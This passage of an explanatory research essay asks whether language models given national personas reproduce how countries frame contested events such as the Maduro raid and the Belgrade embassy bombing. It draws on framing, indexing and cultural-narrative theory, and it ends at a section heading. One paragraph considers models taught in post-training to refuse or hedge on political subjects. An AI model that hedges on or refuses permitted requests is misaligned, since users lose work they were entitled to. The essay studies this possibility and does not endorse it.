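# Can language models given national personas reproduce how different countries frame contested events?

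## What is being tested, and why

Governments and news media in different countries often give different accounts of the same event. A country's national framing is the pattern that recurs in its accounts and distinguishes them from those of other countries. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will adopt a nationality on request. If a user types "answer as a Russian journalist", the model writes in that role. Researchers want to know whether the resulting text frames events the way Russian journalists do.

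The seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shows how much two countries' accounts of the same event can differ. On 3 January 2026, United States forces bombed Venezuelan air defences, fought a gun battle at Maduro's compound and captured him and his wife, Cilia Flores, according to Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*, a digest of the UN Security Council speeches that followed. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Council that the United States had carried out a "surgical law enforcement operation" against two fugitives from American justice. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, condemned an "act of armed aggression" and demanded the release of Maduro, whom he called legitimately elected. Extracts from both speeches appear in UNifeed's *UN / VENEZUELA UNITED STATES* (2026).

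Neither man disputed that American forces had entered Caracas and taken Maduro away, but they disagreed about what kind of act it was. That makes it a contested event, meaning one whose meaning, cause or blame countries publicly dispute. The question is whether a language model, without being given either speech, could produce something like Nebenzia's account when a user asks it to answer as a Russian and something like Waltz's when asked to answer as an American. The answer bears on the larger worry that political reporting will become more uniform as more of it passes through AI.

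### What framing means

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them stand out in a text, so that the text promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A single sentence may do several of these, and a text need not include all four. The speeches of Waltz and Nebenzia do all four, and so does the Chinese envoy's speech to the same meeting, as reported in Xinhua's *China condemns US military action against Venezuela at UN Security Council* (2026).

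| | American account | Russian account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Drug traffickers in power, and a hub for Iran, Hezbollah and gangs | An armed attack on an independent state | A great power trampling on another state's sovereignty |
| Cause | Maduro's crimes and the adversaries he let in | Washington's wish to control Venezuela's resources and dominate the region | An American habit of putting its own power above multilateralism, as in Iraq |
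| Judgement | Lawful | Criminal and cynical | Illegal and bullying |
| Remedy | A trial in the United States | Immediate release of the couple | Release, an end to toppling the government, and negotiation |

The American and Russian speeches both mention Venezuela's natural resources. Waltz treated them as part of the problem, saying that the world's largest energy reserves could not stay under the control of America's adversaries. Nebenzia treated them as the cause of the operation, saying that its true aim was to control the country's resources. A researcher who compared only the topics of the speeches would count this as a match and miss the disagreement.

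The Russian and Chinese columns, on the other hand, are similar. Both envoys treated the raid as a breach of international law and objected to a country setting itself up as the world's judge. A model that wrote nearly the same text for a Russian and a Chinese official here would be making only a small mistake. Other countries did not divide into two camps. Mishra (2026) reported in *Maduro seized, norms tested* that Argentina praised the operation and Brazil said it had crossed an unacceptable line. Denmark refused to recognise Maduro as the legitimate president but still called the raid a dangerous precedent.

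Entman holds that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. In the extracts that UNifeed published, Nebenzia does not mention the drug charges and Waltz does not mention the UN Charter. Wording alone can also change people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 72 per cent of subjects chose a health programme that would save 200 people out of 600, but 22 per cent chose the same programme when the description said that 400 would die. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect equivalency framing and distinguishes it from emphasis framing, where two texts stress different considerations. Waltz and Nebenzia differ mostly in emphasis. Scholars still disagree about what counts as a frame and how to measure one, as Kunjar and colleagues note.

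In some contested events, countries also dispute the facts. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement From Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III* described the balloon as a surveillance craft and its flight as a violation of American sovereignty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023) described it as a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The Pentagon later concluded that the balloon had collected no intelligence while it crossed the country, according to DW's *Chinese spy balloon did not collect information, US says*. That finding clarifies what the balloon did but doesn't settle whether the flight was an intrusion or an accident, so a model can get the facts right and still have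 to choose how to frame the event.

### How a model writes, and what a persona changes

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model first learns these probabilities in pre-training, by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, its developers then adjust the model using example answers and ratings of its own answers until it behaves like an assistant.

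A language model could continue the unfinished sentence "On Saturday American forces" with "arrested", as Waltz would, or with "abducted", as Nebenzia would. The user's instructions are part of the text the model continues, so an instruction to write as a Russian official should make "abducted" more likely. Persona conditioning is just an instruction, usually in the prompt, to answer as a given kind of person, outlet or government. The model normally draws its tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt yields somewhat different text each time. A difference between personas is meaningful only if it exceeds this variation, which is called generation noise.

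The rival framings are present in the text that developers use to train models. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open training set of web pages. They found opposed framings of Crimea in Russian and Ukrainian outlets. The amount of state media text varies widely by country. The English part of the collection has 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, 2.35 million from Chinese ones and 2,091 from Norwegian ones. State media from all countries combined made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025.

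National personas come in four main kinds, and each calls for a different human reference, meaning the real texts or survey answers against which a researcher checks the model:

- A citizen ("you are a shopkeeper in Kazan") should resemble what people in that country tell pollsters.
- A journalist ("you are a Russian foreign correspondent") should resemble the country's reporting, with whatever range it has.
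- A named outlet ("write this as Xinhua would") should resemble that outlet's archive.
- A government ("you are the spokesperson of the Russian foreign ministry") should resemble official statements.

Researchers who confuse a government's position with its country's news coverage can score a model wrongly. CBS News' *Mike Waltz defends U.S. at U.N* presented the law-enforcement account as the Trump administration's argument rather than as its own description. A model playing an "American journalist" that simply repeated Waltz would match the government's framing but not CBS's. The gap between government and press can be much narrower in other countries. China Daily's *China condemns US military action against Venezuela at UN Security Council* (2026), a shortened Xinhua report, appears in a section of the newspaper's website headed "US attacks Venezuela", which already defines the problem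 as a US attack.

### Homogenisation

Homogenisation is a loss of variety across a set of texts. Each text may still be fair and accurate, because the loss shows only when many texts are compared. The concern here is a loss of variety between national framings, and the suspected cause is that news from many countries now passes through the same few models.

News could be uniform long before language models existed. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage included two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and was uniform about the problem, its causes and who was to blame. But this uniformity was within one country, so readers could at least look for arguments for negotiation in the foreign press.

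People fear that shared models will take away this way out. Suppose editors in several countries use the same model to draft, translate and summarise. If it translates Nebenzia's "abducted" as "captured", the text will read fluently but lose the accusation. Headlines are an obvious place for this to happen. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) tests models on headline writing because newsrooms already use them for it and because a story's framing determines what readers think it is about. The paper treats this as a matter of access to information as well as of opinion. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes models as intermediaries in policy work too, where a leaning in one widely used model would reach every office that relies on it.

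Uniform reporting could take two forms. Models might give the same cautious account under every persona, mentioning concerns on all sides without saying who did what. Or they might give one country's account under every persona. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. They paired neutral descriptions of historical events with rival American, British, Soviet and Chinese viewpoints, and found that models favoured particular national narratives.

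A model's default output, what it writes without a persona, also contains framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by people and by 27 models. Models without special training for the task framed the news more often than the human writers did, and both framed political news the most. The exact rates deserve little weight today because the models range from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 generation, and other language models judged which summaries were framed. The study supports the claim that models add framing, but it recorded only whether a summary was framed, not in which direction, so it doesn't show whether all models add the same framing.

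Some people may not mind losing some variety, since much of it comes from state media and readers may be better off without a government's talking points. But someone who never sees the Russian account of Caracas will find it harder to understand what Russia does next. According to Entman, most people do not supply a missing interpretation for themselves.

### The reasoning of the test

A full test of national personas would run as follows.

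1. Choose a contested event and collect real texts about it from the countries concerned.
2. Ask the model to write about the event many times with no persona. This gives the default output and shows how much the text varies by chance.
3. Make the same request under each national persona and change nothing else in the prompt.
4. Compare the persona texts with one another. Whatever difference remains beyond generation noise is the output divergence.
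5. Compare that divergence with the one between the real texts. If it matches in both size and content, the model has achieved recovery. If the Russian is recognisable but cannot finish a paragraph without the word "hegemony", the result is caricature.

If the model can reproduce both national framings when given personas, then it has the knowledge to produce them, even if its default output is uniform. Uniform reporting would then come from the defaults that developers set and the prompts that newsrooms write. Either group could change its practice but might not, and an editor who never asks for a persona would still get the default.

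Failure is harder to interpret because it has at least three possible causes. The model's training text may have included too little from the country for it to learn the framing. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse or hedge on political subjects, so it suppresses a framing it has learned. Or the model may be able to explain the Russian position when asked, but use the same balanced outline for every persona when writing an article. Further tests can separate these causes. If a model reliably picks the Russian headline out of a pair, it has learned the framing, and comparing the same model before and after post-training can reveal suppression.

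Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made that before-and-after comparison for models' own leanings, without personas. They asked seven pairs of models which of two countries had acted more justifiably, and most models showed little national preference until post-training. They concede that a model that appears neutral before post-training may have no preference, or may have one that a multiple-choice question does not bring out. Any persona experiment that finds nothing may likewise have failed to bring out what the model knows, so a success is stronger evidence about a model's knowledge than a failure is.

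Successes need checking too. A prompt that asks for "a Russian who resents American power" already supplies the framing, so the model only has to elaborate. If the event is old and famous, the model may be repeating articles from its training data. The raid on Caracas would be a harder test for a model whose training data ended in 2025, because the model would have to infer the Russian account from a bare summary of the raid and the way Russia framed earlier American interventions.

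### Stated persona and output divergence

A text can announce a nationality and do nothing further with it. These two passages are invented for illustration.

> *This is an invented example of a Russian persona's response.* As a Russian journalist, I see the events in Caracas from Moscow. The American operation that removed Nicolás Maduro raises serious questions of international law. Supporters point to the drug charges against him, while critics warn of a dangerous precedent. The United Nations now offers the best path to a peaceful solution.

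> *Invented example (American persona)*
>
> As an American journalist, I follow the events in Caracas from Washington. The capture of Nicolás Maduro by US forces has started a difficult legal debate. Supporters cite the narcotics indictments, and opponents fear the precedent. All sides should return to diplomacy at the United Nations.

The two invented passages differ in stated persona, the identity that the prompt names or the model announces, but their framing is the same under all four of Entman's headings. Each passage defines the problem as a legal controversy, gives no cause for the raid, withholds judgement and recommends turning to the UN. If the opening sentences were removed, a reader could not tell which passage was which, as they could with the speeches of Waltz and Nebenzia. Yet software that guessed the author's nationality would score perfectly on the invented pair, because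 the first few words of each passage reveal it.

Experiments with political rather than national personas suggest that a persona can change an article's emphasis, but can also change most of its wording while leaving its outline nearly intact. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a system for browsing encyclopedia articles written by models, shows the first effect in three versions by GPT-5-mini of an article on the Malay people under Dutch colonisation. The left-leaning version contains 13 terms from a list of left-associated vocabulary and the neutral version 2, with no change in factual accuracy. *LLMpedia* (2026), an earlier paper with almost the same name, examined structure as well as vocabulary. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, reused nearly the same section headings whatever its persona, with overlap scores between 0.77 and 0.98, where 1 would mean identical outlines. The sentences under those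 headings shared few three-word sequences across personas.

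## Theory: how international relations and area studies explain national framing

A model can change an article's wording for each persona without changing its framing. To tell which changes make a text Russian or American, a researcher needs some idea of where national framing comes from. Specialists in international relations and political communication look to the people with the power to put an interpretation into the news, such as presidents, legislators, media owners and allied governments. Specialists in area studies, who study particular countries through their languages and histories, look to the stories people already know when an event takes place. These political and cultural explanations partly overlap, but they imply different things about what a convincing "Russian" text should contain.

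### Indexing

In the best-known political account, *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), W. Lance Bennett proposed that leading American news organisations "index" their coverage to roughly the range of views that powerful officials are voicing at the time. When Congress and the president disagree about a war, news organisations report the dispute and include outside critics of the war, but they drop those critics once Congress stops objecting, however many people agree with them.

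Journalists can keep their coverage within the range of official debate without being ordered to. They take disagreement among elected officials as a sign that a controversy is legitimate, and an editor can easily defend that rule to an employer or an angry reader. When Bennett asked an ABC executive about a broadcast map that showed red spreading from Cuba to Nicaragua and then El Salvador, the executive defended it as an accurate account of the government's analysis. Tom Brokaw, the anchor of NBC's evening news, asked Bennett what the media were supposed to do about El Salvador after Congress had fallen silent.

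Bennett tested the idea on the *New York Times*'s coverage of the contras, the rebels whom the Reagan administration backed against Nicaragua's government. Two coders recorded the opinions on the policy in summaries of 2,148 news articles and opinion pieces from January 1983 to October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in the news articles, 604 came from American officials and government bodies and 139 from Americans outside government. For three years the House of Representatives repeatedly rejected military aid. In spring 1986 the White House accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the House gave way. Congressional opposition fell from an average of 19 per cent of the opinions in the news to 5 per cent. Opposition on the paper's opinion pages also fell, although public opposition averaged almost 60 per cent in Harris polls.

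Across 17 periods, the correlation between opposition in Congress and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure (1 would be a perfect match). But Bennett measured opposition in Congress by counting how often the *Times* reported it, so the correlation compares two parts of the same newspaper. The events of 1986 are more persuasive, because the House's change of vote is a matter of public record and opposition on the opinion pages faded at the same time.

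Bennett expected indexing to work most consistently in military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and macroeconomic policy. If so, a country's press could look uniform from abroad during a crisis and divided a few months later, once politicians had begun to disagree. A researcher testing whether a model has captured "the American framing" of an event would then need to specify the date of that framing.

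### The propaganda model

Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky described similar coverage in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) but traced it to money and power rather than to professional habit. In their propaganda model, news passes through five filters before the public sees it. Large profit-seeking companies own the media, advertisers fund them, and officials and corporations supply most of the information that outlets can get cheaply. Organised complaints and lawsuits, which Herman and Chomsky call flak, punish journalists who depart from accepted views. The fifth filter was anticommunism, which in the 1980s gave journalists a ready-made enemy. The model doesn't assume that editors knowingly lie, because it holds that media organisations hire and promote people who already have suitable assumptions and believe what they write.

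Their main method was to compare similar events with different culprits. When Polish secret policemen murdered the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko in 1984, American media gave the case far more space and showed far more indignation than when forces friendly to Washington killed priests and nuns in Latin America. They called Popiełuszko a "worthy" victim because an enemy state had killed him.

Bennett thought that explanations of this type did not show how corporate owners' interests influence reporters. Indexing could explain this, because owners and reporters can both describe deference to officials as responsible journalism. The two accounts also differ on what would change the news. Under indexing, a split in Congress is enough to widen coverage. Herman and Chomsky would expect even that wider debate to stay within what owners and officials agree on, so that journalists might argue over whether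 a war is winnable but never over whether it is aggression.

### Two airliners

Entman applied the method of paired events to the shootdowns of two passenger planes. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed 269 people. On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290. Each military said it had mistaken the airliner for a hostile aircraft.

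The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran* recounts Entman's 1991 comparison of American coverage of two airliner shootdowns. Journalists stressed the Soviet Union's guilt and moral bankruptcy when it shot down a Korean flight in 1983, but stressed the difficulty of operating complicated military technology when the United States shot down an Iranian one in 1988. In the first two weeks, *Time* and *Newsweek* gave 51 pages to the Korean flight and 20 to the Iranian one, and the *New York Times* ran 286 articles on the first and 102 on the second. *Newsweek*'s headlines were "Murder in the Air" in 1983 and "Why It Happened" in 1988. Two leading newspapers most often described the Korean shootdown as "brutal" and "murderous", and the Iranian one as "mistaken" and "tragic".

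The two events were not identical, but American officials' statements made them look less alike than they were. The Reagan administration said that Soviet forces had knowingly destroyed a civilian plane. But American intelligence quickly learned from intercepted messages that the Soviets had believed they were attacking a spy plane, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*. That fact would have made the two cases look most alike. Officials also first said that the *Vincennes* was in international waters and that the Iranian airliner was descending towards it, and later admitted that neither was true, as The Nation points out. The United States eventually expressed deep regret and paid $131.8 million but never apologised or accepted legal liability, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

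This pair of cases can't separate loyalty to one's own country from loyalty to an alliance, because the Americans themselves fired in 1988. Herman and Chomsky discuss a case that helps because an American ally fired instead. In February 1973 Israel shot down a Libyan airliner over the Sinai, and the *New York Times* said a debate over blame would serve no useful purpose.

A researcher could adapt Entman's design to test a model by describing one invented shootdown, changing only which country fired, and asking an "American journalist" persona to report each version. A model that has learned the pattern of 1980s coverage should emphasize guilt when a rival of the United States fired and technical problems when the United States did.

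### Cascading activation

Indexing does not explain why some official interpretations succeed and others fail. Entman explains this with a model he calls cascading activation, set out in *Cascading Activation* (2003) and in the book *Projections of Power*. Frames start with the White House and pass down to other Washington elites and then to the media, though Bartholomew Sparrow notes in his 2004 review of the book that some frames reach the media directly. Each level can push a different interpretation back up, but that takes more effort.

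How easily a frame spreads depends partly on what people already believe. American journalists in 1983 were familiar with the image of brutal, calculating communists, so the charge of deliberate murder met little resistance. The idea of American sailors as murderers clashed with habitual beliefs about the country and spread very little. Events that fit no habitual image leave the most room for argument. Entman's political theory therefore includes a cultural cause, and later work suggests that this cause is necessary. *Some dared call it torture* examined the debate over Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Democrats in Congress consistently challenged the White House's account. Under simple indexing, the news should have reported their challenge, but it was largely absent. The study explains this absence with social identity theory, which holds that people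 protect the standing of groups they belong to. For American journalists, those groups include the nation.

Foreign governments can enter the cascade too. Handley's *Cascading activation* examines the argument over whether Israel was an asset or a liability in George W. Bush's "war on terrorism". Handley proposed that American news media may practise "international indexing" when Washington is building a coalition, so that allies' views count as well. Handley still found that a president had more power than anyone else to spread a frame in American media.

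### Strategic narratives

The accounts so far explain framing within one country's press, mostly the American press. *Strategic Narratives* (2013), by Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle, examines how states address one another. A strategic narrative is an account of events that a state promotes to shape how others see its interests. It links past, present and future and has characters, a setting, a conflict and a resolution. Some of these narratives describe the international system, others a country's identity, and others a single issue. In his speech on Caracas, Nebenzia combines two of these types by presenting one raid both as a crime and as an example of how Washington seeks to dominate the region.

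Miskimmon and colleagues distinguish a narrative's formation, projection and reception, because a government may project a story that nobody accepts. For example, Moscow first denied involvement in the downing of flight 007, then said the plane had been spying for the United States, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko declared Soviet borders "sacred". Almost nobody outside the communist world believed the spying claim, according to Time's *Turning on the Heat*. Reception tends to follow alliances, so the approach can explain why allied countries with very different histories produce similar reporting.

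### Schematic narrative templates

James Wertsch, an American scholar of collective memory, starts much further back. In *Voices of Collective Remembering* (2002) he distinguishes specific narratives, which have dates and names, from schematic narrative templates, which are recurring plots that a national community uses to interpret many separate events. His main example is a Russian plot that he calls the triumph over alien forces:

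1. Russia is at peace and is not interfering with anyone.
2. A foreign enemy attacks it without provocation.
3. Russia comes close to total defeat.
4. Russians, acting heroically and alone, drive the enemy out.

Russian accounts of foreign invasion tend to share a plot, whether the enemy is the Mongols, the Swedes, Napoleon or Hitler. People learn the plot from textbooks, films, monuments and relatives, and mostly don't notice that they are using it, but an account that follows it seems true to them. Wertsch asked Russians of different generations to write about the Second World War. Those who had gone to school after the Soviet collapse mentioned fewer specific events than older people did, but told much the same story. A theory of elite debate wouldn't predict this persistence, because the state that had taught the older version no longer existed.

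A template is more useful for some events than others. Wertsch's template predicts that in a war on Russia's borders, Russian writers will cast their country as the party under attack, even if its army moved first. It is much less useful for predicting how they will frame the raid on Caracas, in which Russia was a bystander. A model that used the same plot for Venezuela would be applying the template too broadly.

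### One event, three stories

Societies that share a culture can still frame the same event differently. *One Event, Three Stories* (Pan, Lee, Chan and So, 1999) compares how journalists in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan covered Britain's return of Hong Kong to China in 1997. All three societies write in Chinese and share much of their historical memory. Mainland media presented the handover as a family reunion that erased a national humiliation dating from the Opium War. Hong Kong's media focused on the city's own identity and future. Taiwan's media were more concerned with showing that the arrangement was not a model for Taiwan.

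The interests of the three governments partly explain why there were three stories, but comparing interests alone would not lead a researcher to look for the language of family and homecoming, or explain why journalists in Taiwan had to answer it. For persona experiments, the study also implies that writing a prompt in Chinese does not specify a national framing, and neither does the label "Chinese" if it could include a Hong Kong reporter.

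Research on the domestication of foreign news, or how journalists make distant events relevant to people at home, draws on both traditions. Michael Gurevitch, Mark Levy and Itzhak Roeh (1991) studied television stations that received the same pictures through the Eurovision news exchange and built different national stories around them. Journalists choose an angle partly because of national interests, such as whether their own troops or citizens are involved, and partly because viewers need familiar comparisons. Van Gorp's *The Constructionist Approach to Framing* (2007) offers a way to combine the two traditions. It separates the event, the media text and the frame, and treats frames as part of a culture's common stock, from which politicians and other sponsors promote particular ones. On this view, power affects which of the frames available in a culture prevails.

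### How the explanations differ

| | Political accounts | Cultural accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A government, an elite or a news organisation during one episode | A community and the stories it shares |
| Cause | Interests, alliances and access to the news | Remembered history, schooling and language |
| Time scale | Days to years | Decades or longer |
| Disagreement within a country | Mostly follows divisions among elites | Can persist between generations, regions, and public and state, even when officials agree |
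| Usual evidence | Counts of sources, opinions and words, compared with votes and speeches | Close reading in the original language, interviews, letters, schoolbooks and fieldwork |

Many apparent disagreements between the two groups of scholars come from looking at different material, the difference listed in the last row. A count of hostile words can show that coverage softened in a given week but may miss an allusion to 1919 that Chinese readers recognise. A close reading catches the allusion but doesn't show how common it was.

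### The Belgrade embassy bombing

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five precision-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people. The Pentagon said that it had meant to destroy a Yugoslav military supply office and that its databases had the wrong location for the embassy. War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* reports that the Chinese government found this explanation unconvincing. The political scientist Peter Gries made the bombing central to his work on Chinese nationalism, starting with *Tears of Rage* (2001). According to ChinaFile's summary of his later book, Americans saw the bombing as a tragic mistake, while many Chinese saw it as an intentional crime and the latest in a long series of Western aggressions.

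The political explanation fits several parts of this case. China had policy reasons to object to the whole campaign. Intervention in Kosovo set a precedent that foreign powers might one day apply to Tibet, Xinjiang or Taiwan, and Chinese state media had criticised the war from its first days. Indexing fits the way American outlets treated a rival account of the bombing. In November 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that the Americans had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying messages for Serbian forces. Washington and Beijing both denied it, and the media watchdog FAIR complained that American outlets had not covered the report. Indexing would predict that omission, since no official was voicing the claim, but editors may also have just thought the claim was weak.

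Timing is the best evidence for political control in China. Taru Salmenkari kept a diary of television broadcasts in Beijing that week (*Three Voices of Patriotism*, 2003). On 9 May Vice President Hu Jintao praised the demonstrators' motives but asked people to express their patriotism through hard work. On the seven o'clock news that evening, demonstrators were already talking about their duty to study, and by nine central television had stopped reporting the demonstrations. Over the longer run, according to James Perry's *Operation Allied Force*, press criticism of the war peaked after the bombing and then softened somewhat. The Washington Examiner's *China's Aging Anxious Autocrats*, an American commentary, described the anger as an "orchestrated outpouring" by a regime that needed nationalism to stay in power.

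That last reading goes too far, because Chinese coverage was not uniform. The government condemned the attack at once but didn't settle its public line until the second day, which left journalists about 36 hours to use their own judgement. Salmenkari found that Chinese media were already describing the bombing in terms that recalled the imperialist humiliations of a century earlier. Some provincial stations kept showing the protests after Hu's speech, and Hunan television broadcast a student demanding blood for blood, which was contrary to government policy. Reporters also used the deaths of their colleagues to argue for press freedom, a subject officials were unlikely to have suggested. Salmenkari infers this independence from contradictions between broadcasts and did not interview the editors, so some of the contradictions could have come from disagreements among officials.

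Gries and other area specialists explain what those voices say by referring to the "century of humiliation", the period from the Opium Wars to the Communist victory in 1949 in which foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited China. According to Carnegie Endowment (2001), Chinese leaders and the public compared current events to these humiliations. *Chinese nationalism and the Belgrade embassy bombing* places the bombing in a series of events that includes the Opium Wars and the 1919 decision at Versailles to give Japan the former German rights in Shandong. Gries examined messages that ordinary readers sent to a Chinese newspaper and took their anger to be sincere.

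Other observers found anger that state orchestration does not explain well. Chinese dissidents abroad, who had no reason to help the Communist Party, wanted to go on hunger strike outside American embassies, according to Jean-Paul Tchang. In Guizhou, a poor province far from the embassies, a fellow of the Institute of Current World Affairs spoke to dozens of residents and wrote that the news seemed to have slapped each of them in the face. One man argued that the United States would never accept a more powerful China. Origins' *Bombings, Blood Debts, and Mutual Suspicion* notes that the protesters' slogan, that a blood debt must be repaid with blood, had appeared on banners in Hong Kong ten years earlier, aimed at the Chinese government for killing demonstrators in 1989.

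The best numbers come from the sociologist Dingxin Zhao's *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* (2002). Zhao objected that people who choose to write to a newspaper may not resemble everyone else, so he surveyed a stratified random sample of 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities a few months after the bombing. Three-quarters thought that the US government had bombed the embassy deliberately, and 3.8 per cent thought it could have been a technical error. Zhao agreed with Gries that the anger was genuine, but he saw it as a momentary outrage, with no sign of a lasting turn against America. Asked to rate eight national goals, the students put countering international hegemony last, behind economic development and fighting corruption.

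Zhao's correlations fit poorly with both kinds of theory. Students who used Chinese media more were somewhat more likely to believe that the US government had acted on purpose, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation. Familiarity with the anti-American controversies of the 1990s was almost unrelated to that belief, with a correlation of 0.02. If propaganda or nationalist stories had produced the belief, one might expect a larger difference between heavy and light consumers. This evidence is only moderately strong, however, because there is little variation to explain when most people in a sample agree, and knowing about five diplomatic disputes is a poor measure of exposure to a story that students had absorbed since primary school.

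The interviews suggest a simpler explanation that neither theory easily accommodates. Many students thought the bombing was deliberate because they believed the Americans were too competent to have hit the embassy by mistake. One argued that a military with more than 20 satellites over Yugoslavia would not rely on an old map. Others reasoned that five bombs do not hit the same building by accident. One pro-American student, who had stayed away from the protests, wondered whether the embassy had done something against American interests. These students were reasoning from evidence, though their history may have affected how much benefit of the doubt they gave the United States.

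A War on the Rocks article published 20 years after the bombing described it as almost forgotten in the United States and vividly remembered in China. A model trained only on American text would probably have learned of it as a minor event.

### What each side says against the other

Political scientists often complain that a cultural narrative can fit any outcome. A scholar can attribute an angry Chinese reaction to humiliation and a calm one to the confidence of an old civilisation, and the Carnegie Endowment lists both among the memories that dominate the Chinese national psyche. The complaint is fair when a scholar picks the narrative after the event. It applies less to Wertsch's templates, which set out the roles and the order of events in advance, so a coder who knows the four steps can mark a text as lacking them. Wertsch also treats templates as tools that people use, so someone can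 reject one.

A harder objection is that the state may have written the humiliation story, which War on the Rocks describes as "aggressively peddled by the state". Four days before the bombing, China had celebrated the anniversary of the nationalist student movement of 4 May 1919, with patriotism as the official theme. Gries himself argues that Chinese national history changed from a Maoist story of victory over imperialism to a story of victimhood in the 1990s. If leaders can revise a national memory when their needs change, culture looks more like a slow form of policy. The reply is that leaders can start a story and then be unable to control it. According to the account of Gries's book on ChinaFile, a new generation has taken up an anti-Western sentiment that the party once encouraged, and now uses it in ways that threaten the party's monopoly on political discussion.

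Area specialists object that indexing is hard to apply in a country whose leaders argue in private, because Bennett designed it for the United States, where parties compete in public and a reporter can see how far elites disagree. They also object that political accounts tend to explain which side a country's press takes but not the content of its framing. Such accounts can explain why the Chinese press condemned NATO, but not why it did so with the vocabulary of the late Qing dynasty. Political accounts also assume that audiences will accept the framing elites supply, which audiences sometimes don't.

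Entman's cascade model partly answers this objection, because it makes a frame's success depend on what the audience already believes. A stronger answer is that China's central television changed its coverage between seven and nine o'clock on the evening of 9 May 1999, too quickly for a change in national memory to be the cause.

Chinese reporting on Yugoslavia over a longer period shows how the two could work together. In the 1960s Beijing denounced Yugoslavia's leaders as traitors to socialism who served American imperialism. By 1999 China was friendly with Belgrade, and Yuguang Zhou's study of the *People's Daily* that year is titled *Shared Victimhood*. The change in policy had turned Yugoslavia from the villain's ally into a victim, but the villain was still American imperialism.

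### Rival predictions for a model

If national framing is mainly political, it should follow alliances and change when policy changes. Russian and Chinese personas should write similar accounts of an American raid, and a writer whose country has just changed sides should change their account. If framing is mainly cultural, familiar storylines should persist after policy changes, allies should use different vocabulary and historical comparisons, and citizens of one country should keep disagreeing after their government has adopted a position.

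The speeches on Caracas favour the political prediction, since the Russian and Chinese envoys made nearly the same case. They are a weak test of the cultural prediction, because diplomats at the Security Council argue in the shared language of the UN Charter, whatever national stories they learned at school. Newspaper commentaries or readers' letters would be a better place to look for those stories.

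Researchers could separate the predictions by changing one thing at a time, such as by adding to the prompt that the two governments have reached a settlement. If the political view is right, the accusation should soften, as it did in the Chinese press in 1999, whereas if the cultural view is right, the historical comparison should remain even if the tone is milder. Researchers could also ask the model for 50 letters from different Chinese citizens. If all 50 repeat the foreign ministry's statement in different words, the model has failed to reproduce the range that Salmenkari and Zhao found.

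A model could easily pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose that a researcher asks for a Chinese commentary on the Belgrade bombing and gets this invented reply:

> The attack is a gross violation of Chinese sovereignty. NATO must apologise, investigate the incident fully and punish those responsible.

This is accurate as policy, because those were Beijing's demands. But it has no history in it. With the country's name changed, any foreign ministry could have issued it after losing an embassy. A second invented reply has the reverse problem:

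> Foreign fire has fallen on Chinese soil again, as it did in our great-grandparents' time. They took our weakness for granted then, and they do so now. A blood debt must be repaid with blood.

The plot and the proverb are recognisably Chinese, and a student in Changsha might have shouted something similar. The reply would be badly wrong for a government spokesperson, because the government was trying to calm people down. Which reply deserves the higher score depends on whether the prompt asked for an official or a demonstrator.

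More historical references would not always improve the second reply. Most of Zhao's students knew the nationalist controversies well, but they cared more about the economy than about hegemony, and several explained the bombing by talking about satellites and maps. A model that made every Chinese persona bring up the Opium War could not reproduce the views of the student who stayed home from the protest and wondered what the embassy had been doing.

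## Content analysis: how far real coverage differs between countries

A model's "Chinese" commentary may convince a reader because it matches what the reader imagines a Chinese writer would say. A reader who expects constant references to the Opium War will rate a caricature highly. Comparing the commentary with what Chinese writers have actually published replaces that expectation with a standard other researchers can check.

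A reference also shows how much the personas should differ. If a model's American and British personas write nearly identical articles about Gaza, the model has succeeded only if American and British newspapers also cover Gaza similarly. Researchers measure how much real coverage differs through content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts for topic, attitude or wording. Bennett's coders worked by hand. Most recent projects use language models to do the coding, which allows far larger collections but introduces errors.

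### The Russia-Ukraine war in eleven outlets

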